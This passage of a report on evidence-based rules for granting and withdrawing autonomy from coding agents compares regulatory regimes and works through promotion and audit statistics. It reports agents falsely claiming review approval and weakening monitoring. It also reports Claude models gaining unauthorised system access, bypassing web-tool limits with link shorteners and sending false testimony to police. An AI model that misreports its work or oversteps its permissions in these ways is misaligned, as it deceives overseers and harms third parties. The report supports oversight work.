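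As of late 2026, the relevant duties in force are those for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most agents. Since August 2025, providers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk have had to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules, and it can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The coding company's agent would probably not count as high-risk even when the postponed rules begin, because the Act does not list ordinary software development as a high-risk use. The provider of the agent's model might have to report a serious incident, but the Act would not specify how much experience the company needs before it lets the agent make changes without approval.

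### Where the four systems differ

| | What people count | Who counts it | How permission is lost | What a change triggers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twin-engine jets | Engine shutdowns and engine-hours | Airlines and manufacturers | Shorter limits for an airline, or withdrawal for an aircraft type | A review that depends on how much the new design differs from the old |
| Driverless cars in California | Test miles, system failures, collisions and traffic violations | Companies, with notices from police | Targeted limits, suspension or revocation | A permit modification for seven kinds of change |
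| Medical AI in the US | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | Manufacturers and hospitals | Recall or withdrawal | A new review if the change is significant and outside an authorised plan |
| High-risk AI in the EU (postponed rules) | Serious incidents, and data chosen under the provider's plan | Providers, with reports from users | Correction, restriction or withdrawal from the market | A new assessment for a substantial modification |

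Only aviation ties wider permission to a measured failure rate. California requires a minimum amount of exposure but sets no maximum failure rate. Under American medical rules and the EU's rules, the main decision comes before sale, and later evidence serves mostly to detect problems. A good record in service does not automatically lead to wider permission for a medical device or a high-risk AI system.

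According to Covington, California requires a permit modification for seven kinds of change, ranging from the level of automation to the days of operation, and each modification brings further mileage and safety-case requirements. An ordinary software release that leaves the operating conditions unchanged does not appear to require one, and Waymo's faulty school bus release was of this kind. An advance plan like the one in the FDA's medical rules could have partly closed this gap by requiring Waymo to test each release around school buses, but only if someone had thought to include school buses in the plan.

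All four systems depend heavily on companies to report their own failures, and some failures are easier to hide or reclassify than others. An engine shutdown is hard to hide because the crew, the airline and often air traffic control know about it. California's new measure of system failures leaves more to the company's judgement, because the company has to decide why a test driver took over. If two companies' cars performed equally well and each had 100 takeovers, one company might classify 40 of them as system failures and the other only ten. The DMV could check these classifications by reviewing recordings of a random sample of takeovers, including those the company classed as precautionary.

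## How operators can promote and demote AI agents

No regulator tells the coding company when it may stop approving each change, so the company has to write its own rules for promoting and demoting the agent, that is, for raising or lowering its autonomy level in response to evidence. Researchers published several proposals for such rules in 2026. In all of them, autonomy should depend on evidence and an agent can lose it, but they give little guidance on how much evidence is enough.

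### What the current proposals require

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation set minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from an isolated pilot to real work. The requirements should rise with autonomy, because a person who reviews an agent's output can catch its mistakes. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable when it works unsupervised. The deploying organisation judges the agent by its test scores, but Rabanser and colleagues propose no specific thresholds. They also warn that developers can game the scores, and that a company might treat a good score as sufficient and deploy too early.

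Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, propose more specific conditions for coding agents, which they call evidence gates.

| Level | What the agent may do | Main evidence required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | Suggest code | None |
| L1 | Edit files with a person's approval | A record of which edits succeeded, and a report of how much work nobody has checked |
| L2 | Edit and hand back work without approval of each step | Every claim of completion verified or flagged, and no passwords in the stored records |
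| L3 | Run several agents that build on one another's work | The exact file versions that passed between agents, and proof for at least 95% of completion claims |
| L4 | Merge and deploy changes unattended | A signed history of each change, independently tested results, and automatic loss of the level if performance worsens |

An agent would earn a level separately for each class of task. It would lose the level automatically if repeated tests or evidence from real work crossed a threshold.

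Khan and K S require an agent's claim that it has finished to be proved by a check that ran after the last edit. They examined 45 sessions of one developer's work with a coding agent. About 23% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended without such a check. Of 322 to-do items that the agent marked as complete after editing, only 42% had proof, far below the 95% required for L3. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) found that some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work, which is another reason not to rely on agents' own reports.

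The gates have some weaknesses. The prototype records that a check ran but not whether it passed, so an agent could fail every test and still have "proof". The password condition applies to the stored log, from which Soei removes passwords, so it mostly tests the logging software. The gates also set no minimum number of tasks. If an agent has proof for 20 out of 20 claims, the true share of its claims with proof could still be as low as 86%. It would need proof for 59 out of 59 to show a share of at least 95% with 95% confidence. Khan and K S have not yet built the part of the system that would grant or withdraw levels.

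Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes recalculating an agent's permissions whenever relevant conditions change. The person or organisation responsible for the agent sets a ceiling and a policy. Evidence can widen the agent's permissions up to the ceiling, which the agent cannot raise itself. The evidence must also apply to present conditions. For example, the coding company might let its agent alter the database because tests showed that a backup could reverse any mistake. If the backup system broke down, the agent would immediately lose that permission, even though it had done nothing wrong.

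Each change in permissions gets a new version number. If the agent received permission for a database change at 11:55 and the change was still waiting at noon, a checkpoint in front of the database would reject it as out of date. Shajari tested this mechanism in simulated trading, where it blocked such actions. The tests show that software can enforce the policy, but not how much evidence a policy should demand. None of the three papers reports a trial in ordinary use.

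### A promotion rule in numbers

Suppose the coding company will tolerate at most one harmful change per 1,000 from an agent that works without approval. A change is harmful if it causes a serious failure, or would have caused one if the reviewer had let it through. Before promoting the agent, the company wants 95% confidence that it meets this limit.

With no harmful changes, the rule of three gives 3,000 reviewed changes. If reviewers have seen one, the company needs the number $n$ at which an agent at the limit would have only a 5% chance of one harmful change or none:

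$$e^{-x}(1+x) = 0.05, \qquad x = \frac{n}{1{,}000} \approx 4.74.$$

The requirement also depends on how many harmful changes the reviewers catch. If they catch 80%, they will find only 0.8 harmful changes per 1,000 from an agent at the limit, so the company has to divide 3 by 0.0008.

| Harmful changes seen | Share that reviewers catch | Reviewed changes needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 3,000 |
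| One | 100% | 4,740 |
| None | 80% | 3,750 |
| None | 13.6% | 22,000 |

The last row uses the share of planted commands that Anthropic's testers refused. At 1,000 changes a month, attentive reviewers could finish in about four months, while reviewers like those testers would need almost two years.

If the company plants 50 harmful changes that cannot take effect and its reviewers catch 40, the best estimate is that reviewers catch 80% of harmful changes. But the true share could easily be 70%, which would raise the requirement to about 4,300.

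### Checking the record as it grows

These numbers hold only if the company decides in advance how many changes to count and judges the record once. In practice, somebody will look at the record every week. If a harmful change turns up after 2,000 changes, the company may be tempted to restart the count and wait for 3,000 clean changes in a row.

This rule is much weaker than it seems. An agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of completing its first 3,000 changes without harm, but about a 44% chance of a clean run of that length within its first 12,000 changes. If the company keeps waiting, the agent will eventually complete one, after 19,000 changes on average.

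The company could instead keep the old record and extend the target to 4,740 changes after one harm, 6,300 after two and 7,750 after three. Each target by itself carries a 5% risk of promoting an agent at the limit. If the company tries the original target and then all three extensions, the risk rises to about 11%, and it keeps growing if the company adds more targets.

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a sequential test, which allows for checking after every observation. The company has to name two rates: one harmful change per 1,000, at which it does not want to promote the agent, and a clearly good rate, say one per 10,000, at which it does. It then calculates how many times more probable the record is at the good rate than at the bad one. For $k$ harmful changes among $n$, this ratio is

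$$\frac{0.0001^k \times 0.9999^{\,n-k}}{0.001^k \times 0.999^{\,n-k}} \approx \frac{e^{0.0009n}}{10^k}.$$

Each clean change raises the ratio a little, and each harmful one divides it by about ten. To keep the risk of either mistake at about 5%, the company promotes the agent when the ratio reaches 19 (0.95 divided by 0.05) and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/19. While the ratio is between those values, the company keeps reviewing.

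| Harmful changes so far | Reject if the latest came before change number | Promote if there are no more by change number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 3,270 |
| 1 | – | 5,830 |
| 2 | 1,850 | 8,390 |
| 3 | 4,400 | 10,950 |

The test does not promote a harm-free agent any sooner. No rule with a 5% risk of promoting an agent at the limit can promote one before about 3,000 changes, because an agent at the limit would complete a shorter run without harm more than 5% of the time. But the simple rule of 3,000 clean changes would reject the good agent 26% of the time. A fixed test that rejected it only about 3% of the time would take 6,300 changes and allow two harms.

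Wald's test has almost the same risks as that longer fixed test but usually ends earlier. It takes about 4,200 changes on average for the good agent and 2,500 for an agent at the limit. An agent that causes three harms per 1,000 changes lasts only about 700 changes. If reviewers catch 80% of harms, all these figures rise by a quarter.

Like the rule of three, the test assumes that failures are independent and that neither the agent nor its work changes, but few agents will go four months without an update.

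### Limits on what a record can earn

A company that keeps one record for all of an agent's work may promote the agent for tasks it has hardly done. If 20 changes in every 1,000 involve the database, a clean record of 3,000 changes includes only about 60 of them. From those 60 alone, the company can conclude only that the agent harms the database in at most 5% of attempts. The company should therefore keep a separate record for each kind of task, as Khan and K S propose.

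Separate records make promotion slower for rare tasks. At 20 database changes a month, the company would need more than 12 years to see 3,000. It can have the agent practise on a copy of the database, or promote the agent for routine edits and keep approving database changes. Very narrow categories also make it more likely that the agent will pass a test by luck. If the company runs ten separate tests and the agent is exactly at the limit in all ten categories, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one.

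Records from other organisations are a poor substitute for an operator's own. Zhang used a language model to look for misconduct in 8,600 real coding sessions. Severe cases of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission appeared in 1.9% of sessions from a public collection and 0.0% of sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce. The two groups used different models for different work, so the cause of the gap is unclear, but a company that used either figure to judge its own agent could be badly wrong.

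A good record on single edits is not enough to promote an agent to projects that chain many edits together. Alenezi (2026) calculates in *From Determinism to Delegation* that an agent with a 95% chance of success at each independent step would complete only about 36% of 20-step tasks.

The acceptable failure rate should depend on how much harm a failure does. Reviewing a change is worth its cost $r$ as long as it prevents more expected damage than that. If reviewers catch a share $d$ of harmful changes and each would cost $C$, they can stop once the failure rate is below

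$$p = \frac{r}{dC}.$$

Say that a review takes five minutes and costs $8, and reviewers catch 80% of harms:

| Harm | Cost | Acceptable rate | Clean reviewed changes needed | Time at 1,000 changes a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Badly formatted file | $100 | 1 in 10 | 36 | About a day |
| Product broken for customers | $10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,750 | Under four months |
| Production database destroyed | $10 million | 1 in 1 million | 3.75 million | More than 300 years |

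The costs are invented, but the result is general. A company can learn from experience whether to stop checking for small errors, but it will never have enough experience to stop guarding against the worst ones. Irreversible actions therefore need a cap that stays in place however good the agent's record is, such as a rule that a person must approve every deletion of production data. In Shajari's system, such caps would be part of the ceiling. Alenezi also requires human approval before irreversible actions. The company can keep these approvals few by making more actions reversible, for example by delaying every deletion for a day.

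### Audits and demotion

After a promotion, the company can keep measuring the failure rate by reviewing a random sample of changes. If it audits a share $f$ of changes and auditors catch a share $d$ of the harmful ones, the expected number of harmful changes up to and including the first one they catch is

$$\frac{1}{fd}.$$

If a company audits 10% of changes and each audit has an 80% chance of catching a harm, an agent will make 12.5 harmful changes on average by the time one is caught. This average is the same for every failure rate, but a worse agent reaches it sooner. At one harm per 1,000 changes, that takes about a year, and at ten per 1,000 about five weeks. If each harm costs $10,000, the company should expect about $125,000 of damage by then. Auditing half of the changes would reduce this to $25,000. It is sensible to audit a high share of changes after a promotion and lower it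 as clean audits accumulate.

The sample has to be random. At level L2 of Khan and K S's scheme, people review only work the system has marked as unverified or disputed. If the system wrongly marks harmful work as verified, those reviews will miss it.

The company also needs to set a trigger for demotion in advance. For example, it might return to approving every change if auditors find two harmful changes within 1,000 audited ones. If auditors catch 80% of harmful changes, an agent that causes one harm per 10,000 changes has a 0.3% chance of setting off this trigger in a given 1,000 audits, while an agent that causes 50 per 10,000 has a 91% chance. But 1,000 audits take ten months when the company audits 100 changes a month, so the trigger works slowly unless the agent causes harm very often.

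Some events should lead to demotion the first time they happen. If an agent alters its own log, tries to get around a block or attempts an irreversible action outside its permissions, it has revealed a specific fault that every copy may share. The company should withdraw the relevant permission from all copies and investigate before it does any statistical analysis. Demotion can be automatic because a false alarm leads to a few weeks of extra reviews, which is usually much less harmful than leaving a dangerous agent at work. Before the agent requalifies, a person should check that the company has found the cause and that the agent now passes tests of the same situation.

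### Anthropic's suspension of internet access

Anthropic demoted its own models twice in 2026. It paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its internal ones, after discovering that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during such tests. It also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the conditions for restarting. For its internal tests, Anthropic moved high-risk work to stronger isolation and added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers had to agree to verify that each test environment was sealed and its tasks were solvable. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments stayed paused until someone could review them by hand.

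Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes further misconduct, some of it on websites of US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests*, reports that during a test Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police false testimony about an unsolved murder, and that this came to light two months later.

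*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This narrow demotion removed one permission in one setting and did not apply to customers. Anthropic was responding to conduct rather than damage, since it judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. A rule that counted only harmful outcomes might not have led to a demotion.

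If serious failures can take two months to surface, as the murder tip did, the coding company should wait that long before counting a change as harmless.

The weakest part of the suspension is the condition for ending it. According to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), access will stay off until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents. No amount of evidence could meet that condition if it is taken literally. The suspension also stops the evaluations from producing evidence about how the models behave on the live web. A more practical condition might come from Anthropic's August guidance for outside testers who need internet access, which includes the question of whether the testers can reliably detect and halt a model that goes outside its permitted scope. Anthropic could measure its own ability to do this with planted violations, then restore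 access for a small number of closely watched runs.

### Delay, tired reviewers and competition

Reviewing 3,000 changes before promoting an agent costs $24,000 at $8 each, and most of that money is wasted if the agent is good. Suppose a good agent causes one harm per 10,000 changes, a bad one causes 50, and each harm costs $10,000. If reviewers catch 80% of harms, reviewing all 3,000 changes saves the company a net $96,000 when the agent is bad and costs it a net $21,600 when the agent is good. On average, then, review saves money if the chance of a bad agent is above about 18%. A company with strong earlier evidence that its agent is good could reasonably promote it sooner, at least for reversible work.

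Tired reviewers add little safety. If they catch 13.6% of harmful changes, 5,000 approvals provide about as much evidence as 680 perfect reviews, while 1,000 careful reviews that catch 80% provide about as much as 800. The company would learn more in less time by reviewing fewer changes properly and letting an automatic classifier screen the rest. This means accepting some unreviewed changes before promoting the agent, so those changes should be easy to reverse.

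People can still be careless when more of the work is automated. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. By spring 2026 it was producing new environments faster than it could vet them. Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for problems and required every repaired one to pass a new review. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. An operator that falls behind on reviews can likewise slow the agent down rather than let the reviews become a formality.

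Competition is the hardest objection to answer, because it can make early promotion profitable even when it is unwise. A company has a reason to wait if its agent's mistakes harm the company itself, but a vendor whose customers suffer most of the harm gains from promoting early and loses little if the agent turns out to be bad. Better statistics will not change the vendor's incentives, but customers can demand to see the promotion record, and courts or regulators can make the vendor pay for the harm.

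Companies sometimes slow down despite competition. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that OpenAI had also paused some work on its models over safety concerns. But both companies acted after incidents, and such pauses are easier to sustain if rivals must follow the same rules. Anthropic called for the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way of coordinating its pace as soon as possible.
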